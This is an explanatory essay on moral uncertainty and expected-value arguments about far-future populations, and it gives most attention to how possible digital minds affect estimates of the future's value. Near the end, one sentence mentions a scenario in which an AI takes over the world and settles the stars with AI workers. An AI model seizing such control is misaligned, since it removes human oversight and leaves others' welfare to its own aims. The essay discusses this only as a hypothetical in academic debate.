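# Moral uncertainty and expected-value arguments about distant future minds

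## Choosing when unsure which moral theory is true

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory, or which particular moral claim, is true. It differs from being unsure of the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people alive now poorer and people living later better off. The members of the government may still not know whether to pass it, because they do not know how to weigh the interests of the two groups against each other.

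Catholic theologians, Bartolomé de Medina and Blaise Pascal among them, argued about similar questions in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The modern literature is thin by comparison. MacAskill and colleagues counted one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the subject at length. Moral uncertainty bears directly on arguments about the far future. The future may hold enormous numbers of minds, and most of them may be digital, meaning that they run on computer hardware. According to these arguments, if that is so, even a slight improvement in their prospects outweighs almost anything people could do for those alive today.

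How far that conclusion follows depends on one's view of what makes a population better or worse. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. Adding a happy person therefore improves the world, and adding a trillion equally happy people improves it a trillion times as much. On person-affecting views, adding happy people has no positive value. Some versions count only people who exist now, and others count only people who will exist whatever we choose. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) cites Nick Bostrom's argument that consequentialists who hold the total view should care almost exclusively about the long-run future. Someone who holds a person-affecting view has no comparable reason to create a vast population. This leaves open what someone who is sure of neither view should do.

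People have good grounds for being unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ethics is difficult and that people who have thought about it equally hard still disagree. They also cite a psychological finding that people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can test fundamental moral beliefs this way, but it would be odd if people judged their own reliability well only in ethics.

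Digital minds raise both factual and moral uncertainty. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates the difference with animals. A person may not know to what extent animals feel pain, which is a factual question. Or she may know everything about their biology and psychology and still not know whether they deserve moral concern. The same two questions arise for a program running in a data centre. Whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, is a factual question, even if nobody knows how to answer it. If we knew that the program could enjoy and suffer, we could still be unsure whether its welfare counts, and whether it counts as much as ours.

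### The expected choiceworthiness rule

The best-known proposal for acting under moral uncertainty needs three terms. A person's *credence* in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. The *stakes*, on a theory, are how much difference the choice between the options makes if that theory is true. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

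EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, and the sum runs over every theory she takes seriously. The rule averages an option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighting each theory by her credence in it.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a woman who can avoid some trivial social awkwardness only by lying. She has credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which a little awkwardness cannot override the duty to be honest, and credence 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The numbers are only illustrative.

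| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Telling the truth has an expected value of (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and lying has an expected value of (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is twice as likely to be right.

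The difference in stakes explains this. The two options differ by 110 units if Kantian deontology is true and by 1 unit if utilitarianism is true. Weighted by her credence in each theory, these gaps come to about 36.7 and 0.7. On these figures, lying would have the higher expected value only if her credence in Kantian deontology fell below 1 in 111.

That gives a theory she thinks is probably false a lot of influence over her choice. The result depends on the assumption that a unit of Kantian choiceworthiness and a unit of utilitarian choiceworthiness measure the same thing, which many philosophers doubt. The method also allows fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of a large enough value outweighs every other consideration. The arithmetic doesn't reveal either problem, because it works for any numbers.

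### The analogy with factual risk

Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli defended earlier versions of the rule of averaging over moral theories, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it most systematically. Their main argument is that people already accept this way of reasoning under uncertainty about facts, and that nobody has found a good reason to reject it under uncertainty about morality.

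MacAskill and colleagues build the argument on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Susan, a doctor, has a patient with one of two conditions, which she thinks are equally likely. Drug A completely cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second. Drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. Susan knows that B is not the best drug for her patient, whichever condition he has, but giving him anything else would be reckless.

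In another version of the case, Susan's doubt has a different source. She has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial yields 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte. Giving it all to Charlotte yields 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne. Splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan knows all of this, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare has the same value as a human's or no value at all, and she gives each possibility credence 0.5.

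Treating only Anne is worth 50 whether or not chimpanzees count. Treating only Charlotte is worth 0 if they don't count and 100 if they do, averaging 50. Splitting the vial is worth 49 if they don't and 98 if they do, averaging 73.5. Susan is certain that splitting is wrong, because it is slightly worse than the best option on both of the moral views she takes seriously, yet it still looks sensible. The case has the same structure as the one with three drugs.

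People can be uncertain about moral truths, and need a way to act on that uncertainty, even if those truths could not have been otherwise. One might object that moral truths, unlike diagnoses, are not matters of chance: if the total view is true, it could not have been false. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same holds for the thousandth decimal digit of π. Someone who has not worked out the digit should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

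Their best argument, to my mind the hardest one to get around, would be easy to miss, so it deserves some space.

Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which attributes make something a person. If these two kinds of uncertainty called for different treatment, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding, and it could be worth a great deal of effort to do so, which seems bizarre.

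Anyone deciding how to treat digital minds is in Sophie's position. Suppose an action would give a digital mind a benefit of 100 units if the mind is conscious and its welfare counts fully. Someone has credence 0.5 that it is conscious and, independently, credence 0.4 that the welfare of such a mind counts fully and 0.6 that it doesn't count at all. If she treats the two doubts alike, the action has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, and swapping the two credences changes nothing. She should then prefer giving a human a sure benefit of 30 units. If only the factual doubt matters, the action has an expected value of 50 if the mind's welfare counts fully and 0 if it doesn't count, so the right choice depends on a moral question she cannot answer.

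The analogy between moral and factual uncertainty supports treating both the same way, but it doesn't show that expected value is the right rule for either. Some decision theorists think it is the wrong rule even for factual uncertainty, for instance because it leaves no room for caution about risk. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend the analogy, accept that if these theorists are right, the rule for moral uncertainty should change too.

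MacAskill and colleagues are less accommodating towards the complaint that the rule demands too much. The rule may favour large donations even for someone who gives only a little credence to the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. They reply that the complaint counts the same consideration twice. If a theory's demands make it implausible, that is a reason to lower one's credence in it, and the rule already weights each theory by one's credence in it.

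### The case that moral credences are irrelevant

Externalists about moral uncertainty reject the search for a rule for choosing between actions when unsure which moral theory is true. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on which theory is true, not on how she divides her credence among the candidates. Brian Weatherson defends this position, as does Harman (2015) in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*.

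Harman starts with a person who is 90% sure that morality requires a certain act but thinks that omitting it would be only a minor wrong. The person also thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. The case seems to favour refraining, since a one-in-ten risk of doing something terrible is serious.

Harman argues against the natural thought that people's moral credences settle how they should act. If they did, someone who did terrible things because of a false moral view would be blameless as long as he believed they were right. Harman holds that such people are not blameless, and concludes that people should act as morality actually requires, whatever their credences. The argument has force, because under the expected-value formula a sincere fanatic's own credences would justify what he does.

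Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, avoids this problem by applying the rule to the credences a person ought to have given her evidence. The fanatic's unearned certainty then justifies nothing. Acting on well-founded credences, he argues, counts as a person's best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. MacAskill and colleagues make a related point about Susan, who considered all the evidence and every argument available to her and still could not decide. Restricting the rule to well-founded credences deals with the fanatic, but it leaves the harder case of someone whose evidence was misleading. People will differ over how much to blame that person.

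Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, challenges the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. He argues that some facts are inaccessible even in principle, and innocent ignorance of them excuses. Moral truths are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them arguably excuses nobody, so the reasons for wanting a theory of choice under factual uncertainty do not carry over. The digit of π is a problem for this argument, because anyone can in principle calculate it, yet a person with ten seconds to accept a bet on it should still pay no more than 10 cents. Hedden could answer that moral ignorance is a failing in a way that ignorance of decimals is not. That is plausible for someone who doesn't know that cruelty is wrong, but much less so for someone who doesn't know whether the total view is true.

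Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging between moral theories. Good people care about helping the needy and keeping their promises, while someone who hedges seems to care about rightness as such, which looks like a fetish. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that hedging requires this motive and that the motive is bad. He also argues that a person's motives have little bearing on whether the norm she follows is correct, which seems right, since someone can follow a correct norm out of vanity.

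There is also a threat of regress. If people need a rule for choosing when they are unsure about morality, they presumably need another for when they are unsure about that rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that humans can only go up a few levels, since it is hard even to work out what uncertainty at the fourth level would be, and that everyone who believes in rational choice faces the same problem.

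Some of this dispute is about the word "ought". Susan is certain that splitting the vial is wrong, so if "ought" had only one sense, she could not conclude that she ought to split it without contradicting every moral view she takes seriously. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "appropriate", for what a conscientious and rational person would choose given her credences. An externalist can accept the term but deny that it marks anything important. Yet a donor who wavers between the total view and a person-affecting view has no way to follow the externalist's advice to do what morality requires, even though that advice is true.

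### Following the most credible theory

A simpler rule that she can follow is to act on the theory she finds most credible. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) says that many people already live this way, thinking of themselves as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to behave accordingly.

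The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. In Baker's example, the woman should lie under this rule to gain one unit of value according to utilitarianism, despite a one-in-three chance that lying is a serious wrong. Defenders can reasonably reply that calling the Kantian wrong "serious" next to the utilitarian gain compares amounts of value across theories, and moral theories rarely specify how to do this. If such comparisons are meaningless, the objection fails. The chief attraction of My Favourite Theory is that it doesn't need them.

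A second objection, which needs no comparisons of value across theories, is that the result depends on how one counts theories. A donor might have credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in a person-affecting view, so her favourite theory gives no value to adding happy people. She then notices that the person-affecting view has two versions, one that counts only present people and one that counts everybody who will exist whatever she does, and she gives each 0.3. The total view is now her favourite, so under this approach she should turn to the far future, even though her credence in the total view is still 0.4.

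Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues respond that this splits theories so finely that any real person will have only a minuscule credence in their favourite. They imagine Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She does not know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. Utilitarianism has the remaining 2%, which makes it her favourite theory. She must therefore follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that she should not.

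Gustafsson does not think this objection is fatal. If the critics believe that the 98 versions belong together, they must have some principle in mind for grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If instead they want Tracy to choose the option most likely to be right, they are using a different rule, My Favourite Option, which can lead a person through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off than when she started. The first half of this reply is a little too convenient, since it relies on a principle that nobody has stated.

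An argument about plans changed Gustafsson's mind. A person starts with credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one, and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. If the paper favours T1, she will have to choose between going up, which is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and going down, which is worth 4 on both. If it favours T2, she will face the same choice with the theories swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up in either case.

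Suppose T1 is true. There is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports T1, in which case going up is worth 5, and a 0.4 chance that it supports T2, in which case going up is worth 1. Her plan therefore has an expected value of 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The figures are the same if T2 is true. So before she opens the paper, she can be certain that her plan is worse than always going down, whichever theory is correct. Each comparison is made within a single theory, so a defender of My Favourite Theory cannot dismiss the result by refusing to compare values across theories.

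The choice she faces depends on the contents of a philosophy paper, which may seem strange. Gustafsson removes that feature in a longer version of the case, where chance alone sets the stakes, and the favourite-theory plan still does worse, scoring 5.3 against 6 at the same credences. She could commit in advance to going down and keep to it, but she would then be ignoring the new moral evidence when she chose, and Gustafsson sees no reason why her earlier plan should override that evidence.

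Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option fails in the same way as My Favourite Theory, and so do several voting and rescaling methods when applied only to the options available at the moment of choice. Maximising expected moral value, his name for averaging over theories, avoids this failure as long as a person keeps the same exchange rates between theories throughout. He still thinks that any such rates are arbitrary, but he concludes that the rule might be the best approach available, unless rationality forbids moral uncertainty and requires everyone to be certain of one theory. He admits that this requirement would not help a person who does not know which theory to be certain of.

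## How the possibility of digital minds changes estimates of the future's value

Anyone who gives some credence to the total view needs to know how much would be at stake if it were true. For a choice that affects the far future, the answer comes from multiplying several estimates:

ΔV = Δp × B × N × C × W

Here Δp is the amount by which an action raises the probability of a good future, which in most of this literature means a future in which humanity does not go extinct. B is the probability that someone in that future builds digital minds at scale, N is how many they build, and C is the probability that those minds are conscious. W is the minds' average lifetime welfare, on a scale where a happy human life is 1 and a life worse than no life is negative. Biological lives add a second, usually much smaller, term.

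Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an action raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, B is 0.5, N is 10³⁰, C is 0.2 and W is 1. The product is 10¹⁹ happy lives, more than a billion times the number of people now alive. Someone far more sceptical about consciousness, who sets C at 0.02, still gets 10¹⁸. If they keep C at 0.2 but think the average life would be slightly bad, with W at −0.1, they get −10¹⁸.

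The factors also depend on one another, so averages estimated separately can mislead. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity spending treats the number of catastrophes and the number of future lives as unrelated, although a more dangerous future contains fewer lives.

### How many lives there could be

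The largest figures in circulation come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) reports Bostrom's estimate that known physics allows at least 10³⁵ human lives over the whole future, and at least 10⁵⁸ if minds can run on computers. These are estimates of how many people could exist, not of how many to expect.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They take their scenarios from Newberry:

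| Where civilisation spreads | Future lives, biological | Future lives, digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Newberry calculates each entry by multiplying a duration by a carrying capacity. On Earth, he assumes 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 10 billion lives per century. For the digital version, he divides 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface by the power a human brain uses, which gives a capacity of about 10¹⁴ minds. For the Milky Way, he does the same calculation for the Sun, multiplies the result by the number of stars, and assumes civilisation lasts until roughly the time when stars stop forming. His estimate for the biological Milky Way is 10³⁵ lives in the text and 10³⁶ in the table, but a tenfold difference matters little at this scale.

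Newberry also estimates the expected number of lives, weighting each scenario by its probability. His main estimate is about 10³⁰, which is oddly low given that his scenarios run up to 10⁴⁵ lives for a digital Milky Way and 10⁵⁴ for digital minds in every galaxy we could still reach. A credence of one in a million in the digital Milky Way would contribute 10³⁹ lives by itself. An average of 10³⁰ requires a credence of at most 10⁻¹⁵ in the digital Milky Way and at most 10⁻²⁴ in the 10⁵⁴ scenario, which effectively leaves both out. Yet Newberry thinks it would be overconfident to believe that humanity will never get beyond the Solar System.

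Newberry's report does not list the credences behind its headline estimate of 10³⁰, which happens to equal the entry for a digital Solar System. He describes only one run of the model, for an extremely conservative reader who gives settling the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, gives anything beyond it no chance, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. Newberry reports 10²⁸ lives for this reader. Simply multiplying the inputs gives 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³, and digital minds add only 0.1% to that, so the model must involve another step, perhaps averaging over wide ranges for each input. The headline estimate is most likely low because the largest scenarios get almost no weight. Newberry offers no evidence that would justify such tiny credences.

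The Doomsday Argument would lower all of these estimates. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10⁴⁵ people will ever live, we are among the first 10⁻³⁴ of them, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Our position would be less surprising if the total were smaller. Newberry replies that the argument is contentious, and that a rival principle, on which a person is more likely to exist if more people exist overall, exactly cancels it. He adds that even if the argument works, it implies an infinite expected number of people. That is true only if the possible number of people has no upper limit. If the total cannot exceed 10⁴⁵, the same probability distribution gives an average of about 8 × 10¹², less than Newberry's figure for an Earth-bound humanity. Whether the larger estimates hold up therefore depends heavily on the rival principle, which philosophers still dispute.

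### How little credence it takes

When scenarios differ by dozens of powers of ten, the largest one with non-negligible credence determines the average. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a credence of 0.01% that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10³⁶ = 10³² expected lives, and how the remaining credence is spread over smaller scenarios makes very little difference. The contribution from digital minds far exceeds this figure, just as this figure far exceeds the contributions from smaller scenarios. The table keeps the 0.01% fixed and varies the credence in a digital Milky Way.

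| Credence in a digital Milky Way | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁴³ |
| 0.5% | 5 × 10⁴² |
| One in a billion | 10³⁶ |
| One in ten trillion (10⁻¹³) | 2 × 10³² |
| Zero | 10³² |

The digital scenario contributes more than half of the total as long as the credence in it is above 10⁻¹³. At a credence of 1%, halving the credence halves the total, but excluding the scenario divides the total by a hundred billion. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether a reader thinks the digital Milky Way is possible at all than on how likely she thinks it is.

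Few people could defend a credence below 10⁻¹³. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to imagine learning that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, and to compare their surprise with how surprised they would be to win the lottery. The odds of winning a big jackpot are around one in a hundred million, which is a hundred thousand times higher than 10⁻¹³. Greaves and MacAskill are nonetheless uneasy about resting a case on speculative scenarios. Their main estimate of future lives is 10²⁴, but they also use fallback estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for which they assign no credence to digital minds. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on digital minds, though including them would make it much stronger.

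Every entry in the digital column depends on the premise that computers can be conscious. Suppose each of 10⁴⁵ minds had an independent 50% chance of being conscious. Almost certainly, about half of them would be. But the doubt is mostly about whether computation of any kind can produce experience, and if it can't, the number of conscious digital minds is zero. The expected number is 5 × 10⁴⁴ in both cases, but in the second case it averages 10⁴⁵ and zero. Errors in C don't average out either, because someone who sets it at 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.005 overstates the digital lives in every scenario a hundredfold. Some designs might be conscious and others not, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

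The evidence for this premise is mostly expert opinion, which no existing test can confirm or refute. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The typical respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that someone will create them, and about a 50% chance that this will happen before 2050. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, so the 73% already includes doubt about consciousness. Multiplying it by a separate value for C would count that doubt twice. People who study digital minds presumably find them more plausible than others do.

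### Digital minds by 2050

Newberry's capacity figures depend on how many minds a star could power. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a 2026 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller instead considers how many digital minds people will want over the next few decades. He counts AI systems that show several visible traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. One of his methods adds up likely uses, from virtual friends to robot workers. The other starts from the growth of AI computing power, and in its moderate version he assumes that 0.01% of that computing power goes to digital minds.

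| Year | Estimate from uses (median) | Estimate from computing power (moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 2.3 billion |

The estimate from uses is very uncertain, with an upper end of 91 billion digital minds in 2050. Shiller expects demand to limit the numbers more than computing power does. In his middle estimate, most digital minds are companions, secretaries and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many humans there are to use them. Even over 25 years, his average is much higher than his middle estimate because of a few unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated people or replacement office workers.

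These figures support B fairly well if "at scale" means billions of minds. They are only weak evidence for the 10³⁴ lives per century in Newberry's digital Milky Way scenario, because reaching that number would require a reason to keep making minds long after every human had as many assistants as they wanted.

### What a single action can change

A huge N matters to a donor only if the donor can affect the probability of reaching it. Greaves and MacAskill compare malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, with several ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe. The table gives their estimates of the lives gained per $100 for different sizes of the future. The AI figures are in equivalent lives because they also cover catastrophes that leave people alive but are as bad as extinction.

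| Spending | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety work is more cost-effective than malaria nets, but work on asteroids and pandemics is not. The AI estimate also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that spending $1 billion on safety would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

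All three rows also assume that whoever prevents extinction now secures the whole expected future. Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, challenges this with a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord devised. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

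V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

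fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Halving a higher risk removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter by the same proportion. The model therefore doesn't produce Greaves and MacAskill's trillions, even though it keeps the total view and expected value.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

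Thorstad argues that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, inflate their estimates in three ways. They quote reductions in risk over the whole future, although people can only affect the risk in nearby centuries. They ignore the other dangers that remain after an action reduces one. And they assume that populations will grow to whatever size resources allow.

Bostrom claims that cutting total existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, given 10¹⁶ lives to come. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that humanity, once saved, survives for a billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce its risk to about two in a million per century and keep it there. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Later generations would have to make most of the effort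 to reduce risk and keep it low, and people today cannot make them do so.

Accounting for other extinction risks raises the estimated cost of saving lives through biosecurity. Using one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save years of life at $18 to $50 each. Thorstad adds an extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. With a total risk of 1%, the biosecurity figure is $1,800 to $5,000, which is still worse than global health.

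Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. That is far fewer than the 10¹⁴ that Greaves and MacAskill use as their most cautious figure. The Earth's carrying capacity would then not limit the number of future people, because low fertility would shrink the population long before it reached that capacity.

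Thorstad accepts that digital minds are an exception here. Fertility trends don't apply to software, and a digital population whose makers programmed it to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. This possibility also weakens his other results, because the constant-risk model gives every century the same value. He does test versions in which value grows. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% per century and nearly 50,000v at 0.2%. Digital minds could make value grow much faster than that.

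Suppose digital minds filled the Solar System to Newberry's capacity ten centuries from now, so that every later century held 10²³ lives, about 10¹³ times as many as this one. At a steady risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting that long. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then gain about 10¹¹ times v, instead of a tenth of v. The gain would fall back to a tenth of v only if one's credence that this happens and that the minds are conscious and happy were less than one in a trillion. High constant risk rules out filling the Milky Way, though not the Solar System. Filling the Milky Way would take at least a thousand centuries even at close to the speed of light, and the chance of surviving that long at 20% risk per century is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

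### If the risk falls

Longtermists usually reply to Thorstad by denying that the risk is constant. Many of them believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries while we learn to handle dangerous technology, and then falls to a low level. Thorstad agrees that reducing risk would then be very valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v, where v is the value of one century. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.1v, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

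He doubts that the risk will fall so far. He argues that appeals to humanity's growing wisdom lack detail. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Each country also has an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

These are good reasons to doubt the time of perils, but the longtermist doesn't need to be confident of it. Suppose someone gives just 1% credence to two centuries of 20% risk followed by a risk of one in a million per century. The 10% cut adds 0.02 to the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the next is 0.8, and about a million centuries follow on average. The cut is then worth 16,000v if this hypothesis is true, and 160v after multiplying by the 1% credence. The online essay *Contra Thorstad on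 the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the general point that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-zero credence that the risk will ever fall to nearly zero, which is hard to justify.

Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the risks. He reasonably says the question is too complicated for one paper, but this leaves a large gap on digital minds. A civilisation that could build 10²³ of them would have very capable AI, which might also make the civilisation stable.

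### Tarsney's model of fading influence

A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another online critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics of longtermism pay too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Tarsney addresses this uncertainty directly in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

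To estimate Δp, Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years devoting all its labour to survival, it would raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets Δp at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he considers far too pessimistic.

The donation may later stop making a difference, because a catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it helped to save, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place anyway. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate k, the chance that the donation still matters after t years is e^(−kt). Meanwhile, the amount at stake grows. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time.

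With 300 million people around each star, reducing extinction risk beats public health if k is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. The result is very sensitive to k. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in k makes reducing extinction risk ten thousand times as valuable. If humanity never leaves the Earth, reducing extinction risk wins only if k is below about one in a million per century, which Tarsney calls extremely demanding. Thorstad adds a more realistic pattern of migration, in which settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, and this lowers the 1.3% threshold to about 0.15%.

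The possibility of digital minds outweighs all of these adjustments. Tarsney uses Bostrom's estimate that computers powered by a whole star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. He assigns a probability of one in a thousand to interstellar settlement and, if it happens, one in a million to digital populations of that size. The longtermist option is then worth about a thousand times as much as public health, even if k is 0.001 per year, or nearly 10% per century. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the probability of such populations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, since the technology looks feasible and future people would have intelligible reasons to use it. He concludes that longtermism survives the challenge, but that its advantage may depend on probabilities so small that many people would prefer to ignore them.

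### Whether the future would be good

Tarsney's thousandfold advantage also depends on an assumption, made in a footnote, that the value of a settled star, which can be negative, is at least zero on average outside the scenario with happy digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill likewise assume that people's welfare is significantly positive on average. If W is negative, the total view implies that each extra power of ten in N makes the future worse.

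Digital minds give some reason to worry about the future's value. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, describe how fast such minds might multiply and note that electronics is so much faster than brain tissue that a digital mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. They quote a warning from Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly swamp other suffering. Shiller expects people to build digital minds to meet human needs, so their owners will want them to be useful and may not care whether they are happy. Similarly, humans have not treated farmed animals well when doing so cost money. Many people also doubt that AI will ever be sentient, so they have no reason to check whether it is.

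Greaves and MacAskill describe possible futures in which an AI that has taken over the world, or a dictator who has used AI to entrench his rule, settles the stars with an enormous workforce made up mostly of AIs. The population would be as large as in any optimistic scenario, but its welfare would depend on what the ruler wanted.

The optimistic case starts from the fact that digital minds, unlike animal minds, would be designed by people. An engineer might be able to choose what a digital worker feels, and a contented worker may cost no more to run than a miserable one. Very few people want suffering for its own sake, while many would like there to be more happiness. If even a small part of the future's resources went to creating happy minds on purpose, their happiness could outweigh a lot of accidental misery. This reasoning is plausible if the designers know that their creations can feel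 and have some idea of what makes them feel better. Otherwise it gives little reason for optimism, and at present nobody knows how to measure the welfare of a computer program.

With so little evidence, W is the factor most likely to mislead. Suppose the expected population is 10⁴³ conscious digital minds and, for simplicity, that their average welfare will be either +1 or −1. If a good outcome has a 60% chance, W is 0.2 and the future has an expected value of 2 × 10⁴² happy lives. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is equally negative. A single good argument could move someone from 60% to 40%. A similar change in any of the probabilities in the product would reduce the total by about a third without changing its sign.

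A donor who cannot tell whether the future's value is positive or negative can try to raise average welfare, W, instead of making the future more likely. Raising W from −0.2 to −0.1 does as much good as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2, so this strategy works whether the future is good or bad overall. Greaves and MacAskill count shaping advanced AI as a way to improve the future as well as to protect its existence. However, the effects of this strategy may not last. Extinction is permanent, or nearly so, but as Tarsney points out, later generations can undo a reform of institutions or values, or might have made the same reform anyway. In his model that means a higher k, and a tenfold increase in k can reduce an action's value by a factor of ten thousand.

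## How much an animal or artificial mind counts, and why the unit matters

Measuring a digital mind's welfare on a scale where a happy human life is 1 means comparing two very different kinds of being. Researchers have worked hardest on such comparisons for farmed animals, and the difficulties they met are worse for machines.

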